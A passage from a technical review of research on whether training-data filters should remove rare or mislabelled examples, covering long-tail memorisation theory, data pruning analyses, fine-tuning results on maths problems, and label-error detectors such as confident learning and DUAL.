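The argument so far assumes that every label is correct. To allow for wrong labels, Feldman multiplies the expected error added by each unfitted singleton by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose the rest of the dataset suggests that an odd photograph labeled "owl" has a 0.7 probability of showing an owl and a 0.2 probability of showing a gull. The margin is 0.5, so ignoring the label adds half of τ₁ to the expected error. If the probabilities are 0.4 for "owl" and 0.5 for "heron", the margin is zero and the learner should predict "heron".

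Replacing 40% of all labels with random ones still leaves a margin of at least 0.6 for a singleton. The learner cannot tell which singletons have wrong labels, just as it cannot tell which belong to negligible kinds, so it should fit them all. But if a dataset has hundreds of correctly labelled herons and one labelled "owl", the learner can infer the right label from the others, and fitting the wrong one can only do harm.

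Feldman's condition concerns the error rate among singletons, which can be much higher than in the dataset as a whole. If 10% of all labels are wrong and all the errors fall on singletons, which make up 17% of the data, then 59% of the singletons have wrong labels. With two classes, the opposite label would more likely be correct. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the recorded label is right 41% of the time and each alternative is right only 6.5% of the time, so the recorded label is still worth fitting. Feldman thinks most standard benchmarks avoid this problem because their error rates are low, and Li and colleagues list a low noise rate among the theory's assumptions. The gross error rates of 5–10% that Hampel called normal are high enough to matter if the errors concentrate on unusual cases.

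### Whether one example helps its whole kind

Photographs of snowy owls are not identical, so fitting one helps only if the model then gets other snowy owls right. Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it with a number λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means the model treats the training example the same as other members of its kind. Each unfitted singleton then raises the expected error by λτ₁.

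Benign overfitting can work against coupling. If the mistyped value of 100 in the last section had been genuine, the learner that made a correction only at x = 10 would not have predicted any better at x = 9.9 or x = 10.1. A model that confines every odd example to a single point keeps wrong labels from affecting its other predictions, but it also can't use rare examples to predict similar cases. To get the benefit Feldman describes, it has to apply a rare example's label to similar cases, which means it will do the same with wrong labels.

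A nearest-neighbour classifier has a coupling of 1 if the members of each kind are closer to one another than to anything else. Feldman also proves that strong coupling holds for some linear classifiers when the kinds point in sufficiently different directions. In his example, this is guaranteed when the number of dimensions is on the order of n², which would be 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, real networks may still have strong coupling, but the evidence has to come from experiments. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set) whose accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of these, it depended on only one training image.

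### Learners that cannot fit the tail

Some models cannot fit a rare type of example at all. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with film reviews in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*. They score each review by subtracting the number of negative phrases from the number of positive ones. Most positive reviews score above zero and most negative reviews score below, but a few negative reviews are full of praise that leads up to a bad verdict, so they score above zero too.

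In this model, the positive reviews form a bell-shaped cloud centred on a point μ. A share p of the negative reviews forms a cloud around −μ, and the rare remainder forms one around 3μ, on the far side of the positive reviews, so no single straight boundary can separate the classes. However far apart the clouds are, the linear classifier in the analysis has an error of at least about (1 − p)/2, which is 5% when p is 0.9. A mixture classifier, which fits a separate cloud to the rare reviews, can have an error close to zero if the clouds are far enough apart.

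Bolatov and colleagues' usual settings put p at 0.9 and neighbouring centres four standard deviations apart. With plentiful training data, their model then implies these error rates on a test set that keeps its rare reviews:

| | Trained with the rare reviews | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Mixture classifier | about 3% | 7.2% |

The linear classifier does slightly better without the rare reviews, because it misclassifies them either way and training on them shifts its boundary towards the positive reviews. Removing them more than doubles the mixture classifier's error. Both sides of the filtering debate can therefore be right about the same data if they are considering different learners.

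Bolatov and colleagues then tried real reviews, using 6,920 training sentences and the pretrained language model DistilBERT. They trained only the top layer in one version, which amounts to a linear classifier, and all 66 million parameters in another. They estimated a memorisation score for every training sentence, deleted the highest-scoring ones, retrained both versions and tested them on the unchanged test set. The fully trained version was always more accurate. Its lead shrank slightly as they deleted more sentences, and heavy deletion made both versions much worse.

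The theory predicts the shrinking lead, but this is weak evidence for it. Bolatov and colleagues report no comparison with deleting the same number of sentences at random, and sentences with high memorisation scores include mislabelled ones as well as rare ones. They attribute the sharp losses at high deletion rates to removing ordinary sentences, which their theory does not cover.

### Combining rare features

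In Feldman's theory, a rare example's value is limited by how common its kind is. The example can be more valuable if a model can combine what it learned from several rare examples. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove this for linear models trained on examples that each contain a few features, most of them common and some very rare.

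The idea resembles working out prices from shopping receipts that show only the items and the total. Hundreds of receipts with milk and bread show that milk costs 2 and bread 3. One receipt for milk, bread and saffron totals 14, so saffron costs 9. Another, for milk and caviar, totals 32, so caviar costs 30. A basket of saffron and caviar should cost 39, even though no receipt has both. If a filter had deleted the saffron receipt as an oddity, the estimate for every later basket with saffron would be 9 too low.

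Zhou and colleagues show that, when there is no noise, a learner that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data recovers the common features exactly. It also recovers most of the rare features in the training data, including many that appear only once. The proof assumes that rare features seldom appear together, because a single receipt with both saffron and caviar would show only the sum of the two prices. With noisy totals, the error on a new combination grows with the noise and with the number of rare features in it. The benefit can be large because 100 rare features form 4,950 pairs, almost none of which will be in the training data.

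Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten symbols. Most of the symbols were ordinary digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9 and appearing exactly once in the training data. Each test problem contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. The table gives the test loss without weight decay, when the networks memorised the training data, and with strong weight decay, which prevented memorisation.

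| Network | Memorising | Not memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a value for each symbol | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Combines the symbols' features with a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Combines the symbols' features with a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The first three networks process each symbol separately before combining them, and all of them did much better when they memorised. The network that mixed the images from the start failed whether or not it memorised, although it fitted its training data almost perfectly. A rare example therefore helps with new combinations only if the architecture lets the network store it in a form that can be combined with others.

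This result is narrower than it may appear. The test problems reused the same ten images of characters, so the networks had to recall the value of a familiar picture but not recognise a new drawing of the character. The networks were also small and the task was artificial. Zhou and colleagues note that memorising can hurt when a rare feature has the wrong label or coincides with something irrelevant. In the receipts example, a mistyped total would make the estimate for every later basket containing saffron wrong by the same amount.

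### Exceptions worth remembering for themselves

An example that resembles no other can also be worth keeping if users will ask about it. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a learner that needs both a general rule and a list of arbitrary facts, much as an English speaker needs the rule behind "jumped" and the exception "went". In their model, most training labels follow a rule and a fraction ε are random. They measure how well the learner applies the rule to new inputs and how many of the random labels it can recall.

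With two classes and 10% of labels assigned at random (ε = 10%), half of the random labels match the rule by chance, so 5% of all labels contradict it. In the training data, these labels are identical to ordinary label errors. Whether they count as errors or facts depends only on how people use the model. A filter that removed every example that contradicts the rule would make the rule easier to learn but would also remove the exceptions.

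Farné and colleagues find that a model with enough spare capacity can both learn the rule and store the facts. These goals often conflict in kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Some regularisation can improve the rule but reduces recall of the facts, and only special choices of the similarity measure give the best possible rule together with perfect recall. In a test on small photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features reduced this conflict substantially. So even if keeping every example is right, fitting every example exactly can make the learned rule less accurate, depending on the learner.

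### Suppressing memorisation directly

The most direct test is to keep all the data and stop the network from memorising. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and trained an additional output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The extra labels have no pattern, so this layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. On ImageNet it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, though the network itself was learning only the real ones. Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, which pushed it towards features that many images share.

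The effect of suppressing memorisation depended on the data. On the full ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On small subsets of ImageNet it brought no gain, and on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes, it lowered accuracy. It helped considerably when 10% of the ImageNet labels were wrong. Becker and colleagues also used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With memorisation suppressed, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 images.

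The gain on the full ImageNet is weak evidence against Feldman because the network was still memorising. Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last of 12 layers, and memorisation increased in some of the earlier ones. When they penalised all 12, memorisation fell throughout and test accuracy did not improve. The result for rare classes supports Feldman more clearly, although those classes had up to 80 images each, whereas the theorem concerns a single example.

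Becker and colleagues also question what the memorisation score measures. On CIFAR-100 it had almost no correlation (0.08) with how often the extra layer predicted an image's random label. If a dataset contains two nearly identical images of snowy owls, deleting one leaves the other, so both get low scores even if the network has memorised them both. They argue that Feldman's score measures whether the model can generalise to an example from the rest of the data. This is arguably the right quantity for the long-tail theory, because an example is irreplaceable only if the model can't learn the same thing from the rest of the data. But filtering out both owls does more damage than their separate scores suggest.

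### Whether the test data contain the same tail

The α² in the numerator of τ₁ is the product of how often a kind appears in training and how often it appears when people use the model. Feldman's model assumes that these two frequencies are equal. If snowy owls are ten times as common in users' photographs as in the training data, fitting the one snowy owl in training is worth ten times as much, and if no user ever submits a snowy owl, fitting it is worth nothing.

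Benchmarks can depart from this assumption in ways that favour memorising. In the version of ImageNet with rare classes, those classes are rare only in the training data. They come up far more often in the test set, which is unchanged, so a network that fails to learn them loses more accuracy than it would if the frequencies matched. Bolatov and colleagues' deletions created a similar mismatch by shortening the tail of the training data but not of the test data. Such tests are fair for a developer whose filter removes kinds of example that users will still submit, but not for one whose users' data lack the same tail.

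CIFAR-100 has a different flaw: many of its test images are near-duplicates of training images. A model that has memorised a training image can classify its near-duplicate correctly without being able to recognise other images of the same kind. When Becker and colleagues repeated their experiment with new test images in place of the duplicates, suppressing memorisation did less damage.

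## The view that it depends on data size, label quality and the filter

Some researchers have tried to calculate when removing examples helps. They assume a simple source of data and a simple learner, work out the error on new data under different filters, and look for the point where the best filter changes. In their models, which filter is best depends on the number of examples, the share of wrong labels and the accuracy of each filter.

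### Scarce and plentiful data

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "owl" if the total is positive and "not owl" if it is negative. The inputs with a total of exactly zero form its decision boundary. In their model, one perceptron (the teacher) labels random inputs, and another (the student) has to recover the teacher's boundary from those labels. Every label is therefore correct. They prune the data in four steps:

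1. Train a rough student, called the probe, briefly on all the data.
2. Give each example a margin, which is the probe's total with its sign reversed if the label is "not owl".
3. Keep a chosen fraction of the examples, either those with the smallest margins (the hard ones) or those with the largest (the easy ones).
4. Train a new student from scratch on what remains.

Whether keeping the hardest examples helps depends on the number of training examples per model weight. When this number is small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than keeping the easiest or a random selection of the same size. When it is large, keeping the hardest is much better than random selection.

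If owls are the birds with heads wider than some unknown cut-off, and a learner has the head widths of 10,000 birds, the few birds closest to the cut-off determine its position and the rest add nothing. If the learner instead has hundreds of measurements of only a few dozen birds, it still has to find which measurements matter, and the clearest owls and non-owls are the most useful for that.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a neural network trained on parts of CIFAR-10. They ranked the images by the size of the network's error early in training. They think earlier researchers missed the switch because they started with large datasets.

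Without pruning, the student's error falls in proportion to one over the number of examples, so halving it takes twice the data. Keeping a fixed fraction of hard examples makes the error fall faster at first, but the rate eventually slows to what it was without pruning. The gain lasts only if the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the dataset grows. Each kept example then continues to add new information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

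All this assumes that the probe has found the teacher's boundary exactly. If the probe's boundary is 10° off, it mislabels 5.6% of inputs (10/180), and examples close to its boundary may be far from the true one. With plenty of data, keeping less than 24% of the examples then brings no further gain. At 20° off, the limit is 46%.

Most of these comparisons are between a pruned dataset and a random subset of the same size, so they show how to save computation. On ImageNet, training on the hardest 80% of images gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them, but only when the images were ranked by the best of the ten difficulty scores that Sorscher and colleagues tried. The saving was larger for a network pretrained on a bigger image collection. Fine-tuning that network on 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat fine-tuning it on the whole dataset.

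### Wrong labels

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended this kind of model to labels that may be wrong. They use three linear classifiers: the true rule, the generator, which labels the training data, and the oracle, which does the filtering. The generator's quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones, and the oracle's quality, ρ\*, is the corresponding cosine for the oracle. The generator's error rate is

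arccos(ρ) / π

so a generator that is 18° off has a ρ of 0.95 and mislabels 10% of the data.

For each input, the oracle computes a weighted sum t. "Keep hard" keeps the examples with t close to zero, and "keep easy" keeps those with t far from zero. Neither rule uses the recorded label. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse a stricter version that discards every example whose label contradicts the oracle. The learner receives the surviving examples but not the oracle's weights.

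Their Theorem 2 fixes the share of examples to keep. It assumes far more examples than input dimensions, a learner with almost no regularisation, and an oracle whose weights point at least roughly the same way as the generator's. Among all rules that treat the two sides of the boundary alike and keep that share:

- Keep hard gives the lowest error if the generator and the oracle are both excellent (ρ and ρ\* approach 1).
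- Keep easy gives the lowest error if the generator is poor (ρ is below 1) and the oracle is excellent.

The advice reverses because a generator with a tilted boundary makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary. If the tilt is 18°, an example 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary has a 38% chance of a wrong label, compared with 0.1% for an example one standard deviation away. The next table gives the error rates that the model implies with a perfect oracle and 100 training examples per input dimension.

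| Examples kept | All labels correct | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Hardest tenth | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random tenth | 7.9% | 12.6% |

In the right-hand column, a learner trained on everything copies the generator's tilt, and more data with the same tilt would not correct it. About 42% of the labels in the hardest tenth are wrong. The easiest tenth has almost no wrong labels, so training on it gives the same error as it would with a perfect generator.

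The large gain from keeping only the hardest tenth of a correctly labelled dataset is probably due in part to the type of classifier. Dohmatob and colleagues' classifier fits the numbers +1 and −1 by least squares, so an output of 3 for an owl labelled +1 counts as an error of 2, even though the owl is classified correctly. Examples far from the boundary therefore distort the fit even when their labels are right. A classifier without this defect would gain less from deleting them.

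The theorem also treats every generator with ρ below 1 as poor. It gives no figure for how many wrong labels would reverse the advice when the dataset is limited.

### Whether to prune at all

Theorem 2 compares rules that keep the same share of the data, so it cannot tell a developer whether to remove anything. Dohmatob and colleagues looked at that question by varying the share from almost nothing to everything, in four situations:

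| | Good labels | Poor labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Many examples | Keep a small, hard subset | Keep everything |

Pruning won in only one of the four, but the comparison was narrow. It covered keep hard and random selection, and left out keep easy. With poor labels and many examples, the previous table shows keep easy beating the full dataset by a wide margin, provided that the oracle is perfect. The advice to keep everything when labels are poor therefore applies to developers who have no accurate filter or who would use it to select hard examples. (The description of the filter also contains a slip. It gives the oracle the same quality as the generator and a cosine of 0.5 between the two, which is impossible when both match the true rule, so the exact filter behind the one favourable case is unclear.)

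Dohmatob and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet in which one pretrained model both labelled and filtered the images. When that model had been trained on 160,000 images, keeping easy examples worked better. When it had been trained on 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better, and the final accuracy came close to that from the original labels. This fits the theory, but a model trained on more images is both a better labeller and a better filter, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

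### Fine-tuning on mathematics problems

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain a disagreement about language models. Several groups fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They then measured the percentage of problems it answered correctly on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for American high-school students.

| Training examples | All questions | Hard questions only |
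|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 56.7 (curated) | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4 |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1 |
| 59,000 | 53.3 | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| 1 million | – | 64.9 |

On the full test, training on 1,000 curated examples worked as well as training on the 59,000 they were chosen from. On the hard questions, accuracy mostly rose with the amount of data. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model is a strong generator for most of the questions, so a small set of hard examples is enough to refine it. They argue that it is a weak generator for the hard questions, so it needs many more examples there.

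The figures are weak evidence for this because the two columns come from different studies, which used different sets of 1,000 examples. The scores of 56.7% and 53.3% also differ by only one correct answer on 30 questions, 17 against 16. The 56.7% depended on budget forcing, which makes a model continue reasoning when it tries to stop. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 50.0%, or 15 correct answers, without it. The paper describes the full 59,000 examples as offering no substantial gains over the 1,000, which suggests that the full set was slightly ahead in a like-for-like comparison. Even so, the further 58,000 examples added remarkably little.

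The theory's terms don't match the experiments well either. In the theory, the generator is whatever labelled the training data. For Muennighoff and colleagues, Google's Gemini, not the base model, wrote the solutions, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 curated solutions correct. If wrong solutions count as wrong labels, this generator was poor, and by Theorem 2, easy examples would have been the better choice. Muennighoff and colleagues chose hard ones, and accepted wrong answers because they wanted the model to learn a way of reasoning.

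Their selection was also very different from an outlier filter. They removed questions with technical or formatting problems, which cut the pool from 59,029 to 51,581, and then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They chose most of the final set by repeatedly picking one of 50 subjects at random and drawing a question from it, favouring those with long solutions. Subjects with few questions were as likely to be picked as common ones. Choosing questions at random, or by diversity or length alone, gave much worse results.

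The hard-question figures come from Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They trained the models that used up to 20,000 examples themselves, and took the models trained on 114,000 and a million examples from other groups. This difference in source may be why accuracy drops between 10,000 and 114,000 examples. Overall, they found that accuracy on hard questions rose with the logarithm of the dataset size and levelled off at about 65%.

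Sun and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why hard questions need more data. A hard question has several steps, and a model must get all of them right. The researchers split one question into four parts and tested a model that had been fine-tuned on a small curated set. It got the parts right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. These rates multiply to 19%, and the model solved the whole question 12.5% of the time. On this account, more training examples help by making each step more reliable, even if the quality of the generator doesn't change.

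Sun and colleagues also found little benefit from careful selection: training on problems resembling the test questions changed accuracy by only about one percentage point compared with random ones. Unlike Muennighoff and colleagues, they had already removed solutions with wrong answers, and their solutions came from a different model, DeepSeek R1. Selection may matter less when the examples to choose from are already good.

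### Filters trained on the data they filter

Sorscher and Dohmatob's theories mostly assume a filter that has access to the true boundary or learned it from other data. A developer usually has to train the filter on the data being filtered. In *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, Cui and Lu (2026) worked out the error of a linear classifier in that situation.

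In one of their examples, the two classes form overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. They train a classifier on all the data, discard the examples it misclassifies, and train a second classifier on the rest. The second classifier is more accurate.

This works even though the filter is crude. The clouds overlap so much that even the best possible classifier gets 21% of correctly labelled examples wrong. Filtering with that classifier would discard 33% of the data, and about half of the discarded examples would have correct labels. But the share of wrong labels in the remaining data would fall from 20% to 6%. Losing the correct examples does little harm here because the two clouds contain no rare kinds of example, so thousands of similar ones remain.

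Cui and Lu point out that they kept the regularisation fixed, as earlier theorists had. A stronger penalty on large weights also reduces the influence of wrong labels, and might give the same improvement without discarding any examples. Nobody has yet worked out how much pruning would still help if the developer tuned the penalty too.

They also found a problem with the advice to keep easy examples when data are scarce. They considered a developer who has many unlabelled inputs but can pay to label only some of them. The developer labels a random batch, trains a filter on it, and uses the filter to choose the remaining inputs to label. With one input per dimension, keeping easy examples beat keeping hard ones when the filter knew the true boundary, but was consistently worse when the filter had to learn from the first batch. Examples that look easy to a filter with a wrong boundary mostly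 confirm that boundary, so the final classifier repeats the filter's mistake. Sorscher and colleagues' theory advises developers with little data to keep easy examples, but these developers are the least able to identify them.

The size of the first batch also matters. If it is too small, the filter is poor, and if it is too large, little of the budget is left for the examples the filter chooses. Cui and Lu found the lowest error at a size between these extremes, both in their theory and on chest X-rays of patients with suspected pneumonia.

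The best rule can keep a mix of easy and hard examples. In one of Cui and Lu's settings, a mixture of examples very close to the boundary and very far from it beat either group alone. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, for learners that predict a number instead of a class, some combination of the two extremes always does at least as well as any other rule of the same type.

### How much a score can discard

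Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved limits on filters that score each example separately and keep a fixed share with the best scores. When the dataset is very large, such a filter keeps everything in one region of the space of possible examples and discards everything else. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the filter also discards any new examples from outside that region.

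Ayed and Hayou call a filter valid if, as the dataset grows, the trained model's error approaches the lowest that this kind of model can reach. Random selection is valid. For two-class problems, they prove that if the score uses the label and the model is flexible enough, the filter is not valid when the share of data kept falls below some threshold. The result is then worse than with random selection, however much data the developer has. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any score of this type fails on some distribution of data when the share kept is small enough.

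This can happen with a filter that keeps hard examples. Suppose the score is the gap between the label (1 for "owl", 0 for "not owl") and the true probability of an owl. Among inputs that are owls 95% of the time, the owls have a gap of 0.05 and the few non-owls have a gap of 0.95. On the boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, every example has a gap of 0.5. As the developer keeps fewer examples, the filter removes those near the boundary and keeps those with unlikely labels. When Ayed and Hayou kept 20% of the data in a simulation, the two classes had swapped sides.

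They found a similar weakness in real networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three popular scores did worse than random selection when they kept less than about 30% of the data, though one came close to random when they computed it very early in training. On artificial data, keeping hard examples worked well when a straight boundary separated the classes and every label was correct, as in Sorscher and colleagues' setting. It did badly when the boundary was curved or the labels were noisy.

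Ayed and Hayou propose choosing part of the kept data at random from the examples the filter would discard, and giving those examples more weight. If the developer keeps 20% of the data, nine tenths of it chosen by score and one tenth at random, each random example has to count about 41 times as much as a scored one. This correction makes any such filter valid. In their simplest simulation, when they kept a moderate share of the data, the corrected filter matched random selection while using a third to a half as much data. When they kept only 10%, plain random selection did better.

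The proofs apply when the dataset is large and the model's size stays fixed as the data grows, and they may hold only for unrealistically large models. They also give no general threshold. An outlier filter that removes 2% of a dataset has r = 0.98, far above the range where Ayed and Hayou saw failures. But it still permanently excludes a region of the data, and the damage depends on how much users need from that region.

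### Near the boundary is not the same as rare

In these theories, an example is hard if it lies near the boundary between two classes, which is different from being rare. A photograph of a common barn owl at dusk that could be mistaken for a heron is near the boundary but belongs to a large subpopulation. A sharp photograph of the only snowy owl in the dataset is rare but may be far from the boundary.

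A filter with a single straight boundary classifies the rare negative film reviews in Bolatov and colleagues' model as clearly positive. The table compares one of these reviews with an ordinary review that contains equal amounts of praise and criticism.

| Rule | Ordinary review near the boundary | Rare negative review full of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hard, by distance from the boundary | Stays | Goes |
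| Keep easy, by distance from the boundary | Goes | Stays |
| Keep only labels that the filter agrees with | Depends on its label | Goes |
| Keep the lowest losses | Goes, if the cut-off is strict | Goes |
| Keep the highest losses | Stays, unless the cut-off is strict | Stays |

Dohmatob and colleagues' rules appear in the first three rows, so following their advice to keep hard examples when labels are excellent would remove the rare reviews. A developer who ranked the same reviews by loss and followed the same advice would keep them. Whether a rare example counts as "hard" or "easy" therefore depends on the score the developer uses.

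The theories also have no equivalent of a rare example such as a snowy owl. Their inputs come from one or two smooth distributions, and a single rule labels all of them, so the information in any example is also available from others. In the long-tail theory, rare examples are valuable because nothing else in the data can replace them.

Sorscher and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet bear more directly on rarity than their theory does. In place of the margin, they ranked images by other scores, and the two best were the memorisation score and the distance from an image to the nearest of many cluster centres. In the class "black swan", the images ranked as easy were near-copies of one another, and the hard ones looked unusual. Training on the hardest 80% of ImageNet therefore removed the most typical images and kept the outliers, the reverse of what an outlier filter does, with almost no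 loss of accuracy.

ImageNet's creators curated it carefully, so its outliers are more likely to be valid pictures than those in a raw web crawl. Filtering with any of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tried also made the classes more unequal in size, and accuracy was lower until they rebalanced the classes by hand.

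## Whether a filter can tell a rare example from an error

If a filter could separate errors from rare examples, both sides would delete the errors and keep the rest. But a filter has no access to the true labels and can only check each label against the other examples. It can catch a heron labelled "owl" among hundreds of correctly labelled herons, but it can't check the label on the only snowy owl because there are no others to compare it with. This is the problem with singletons that Feldman described.

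### Confident learning

One common detector is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the others and use it to give every example a probability for each class, so that no model judges an example it has trained on.
2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the models give to that class on examples carrying its label.
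3. Flag an example if a class other than its own reaches its threshold. If several classes reach theirs, the most probable one counts as the likely true label.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train on the rest.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for "owl", 0.8 for "heron" and 0.75 for "gull". If the model gives "heron" a probability of 0.9 for a heron labelled "owl", the method removes the example because 0.9 is above the "heron" threshold. It keeps the snowy owl if the model gives "gull" 0.5 and "owl" 0.3, since neither reaches its threshold, but removes it if the model gives "gull" 0.8. The method therefore keeps rare examples when the model is unsure about them and removes them when the model is confidently wrong.

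Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested confident learning, a method for finding label errors, on CIFAR-10 after changing some of the labels. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the method flags.

| Wrong labels | Pattern of the errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Every confusion between classes occurs | 67% | 86% |
| 20% | 60% of the possible confusions never occur | 70% | 88% |
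| 40% | Every confusion between classes occurs | 78% | 91% |
| 40% | 60% of the possible confusions never occur | 77% | 84% |

In the first row, 10,000 of the 50,000 training images have wrong labels. The method finds about 8,600 of them but also flags about 4,200 correctly labeled images, about a tenth of the total. Losing 4,200 random images would matter little in a dataset this size, but these are the images a model rates as least typical of their class, so they are likely to include the rare examples.

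### What people found among the flagged examples

Precision usually falls when errors are scarcer, because there are more correct examples to flag by mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known test sets in their original state and showed the flagged examples to paid workers. Five workers judged each one, and it counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with the recorded label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors, but the share varied widely:

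| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |

The workers checked only flagged examples, so the filter's recall is unknown, and the average error rate of 3.3% across the ten test sets is a lower bound.

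Several of the false alarms were rare examples. One photograph, labelled as an aeroplane, was taken from inside the cockpit, with the runway ahead and only part of the nose in view. Another showed a small part of an antique sewing machine. Both were labelled correctly, but deleting the flagged images from a training set would have removed them.

"Error" also covers several kinds of problem. For 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, most workers agreed on the label the model had suggested. For another 597, most thought both labels applied, and for 293, most thought neither did. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598. In a sample of 500 flagged images from the ImageNet training set, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang found that 58% had some issue, but this included images showing two objects and images from overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub". ImageNet also contains the class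 "maillot" twice.

### Using the whole course of training

A network usually learns the common pattern first and memorises wrong labels later, so its early predictions can expose errors that are no longer visible in its final ones. The area-under-the-margin method uses this by averaging an example's margin over every pass through the data. Training on the other herons pushes the network towards "heron", so a heron labelled "owl" has a strongly negative margin until the network memorises it. An unusual but correctly labelled owl should have a margin nearer zero, unless it looks like a gull. Training on gulls then pushes the network away from the correct label in the same way.

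*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors of wrong labels on images and tabular data, with both artificial and real errors. Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal. No detector was best in every setting, and the ranking changed with the type of error, the number of classes, the network and the length of training. The most reliable was a variant of the area under the margin that averages the predicted probabilities over training before computing the margin.

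Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, tried to separate hard examples from wrong ones by looking at how much the predictions move. Their score, called DUAL, takes the probability of the recorded label over ten successive passes through the data and multiplies two numbers:

(1 − average probability) × (standard deviation of the probability)

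The method multiplies the standard deviation of the model's probability for an example's label by one minus the average probability. It then averages this product over the early part of training, and the developer keeps the examples with the highest scores. An owl photographed at dusk might have an average probability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives 0.12. A typical barn owl with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.02. A heron mislabelled "owl" stays near zero throughout, so with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 it gives about 0.005 and is removed first. A loss-based score would group the dusk owl and the heron as hard examples.

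Cho and colleagues gave 20% of the images in CIFAR-100 a random wrong label, trained a network for 30 passes over the data and kept half of the images. Only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images remained, whereas a random half would have kept about 5,000. The share of wrong labels fell from 20% to under 0.5%.

In this test, DUAL discarded nearly 99% of the mislabeled images, but only 40% of the images it discarded were mislabeled. The other 15,116 of the 25,000 had correct labels, and they made up more than a third of all the correctly labeled images. Many of these were probably redundant, but a snowy owl that the network had not begun to learn by the thirtieth pass would have a score as low as the heron's. Accuracy still rose, from 65.3% with all the data to 74.8% after pruning 20%, 75.4% after pruning 30% and 73.4% after pruning 50%. The same network reached 78.9% when trained on the full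 dataset with its original labels.

### Two pruning scores that keep the errors

Many pruning scores rank examples by difficulty and discard the easy ones first, which works badly when the hardest examples are errors. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, showed this for the forgetting count and for the EL2N score, which measures the size of the network's error early in training. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset of ten bell-shaped clusters of points, and gave 30% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy fell sharply as they pruned, because the mislabelled examples had the highest scores and were removed last.

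Removing the hardest examples first instead of last fixed most of the problem, and accuracy initially rose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the reversed EL2N ranking did about as well as an ideal one that removed all the wrong labels first. High scores were a good indicator of errors, and the mistake was to treat them as a sign that an example was valuable.

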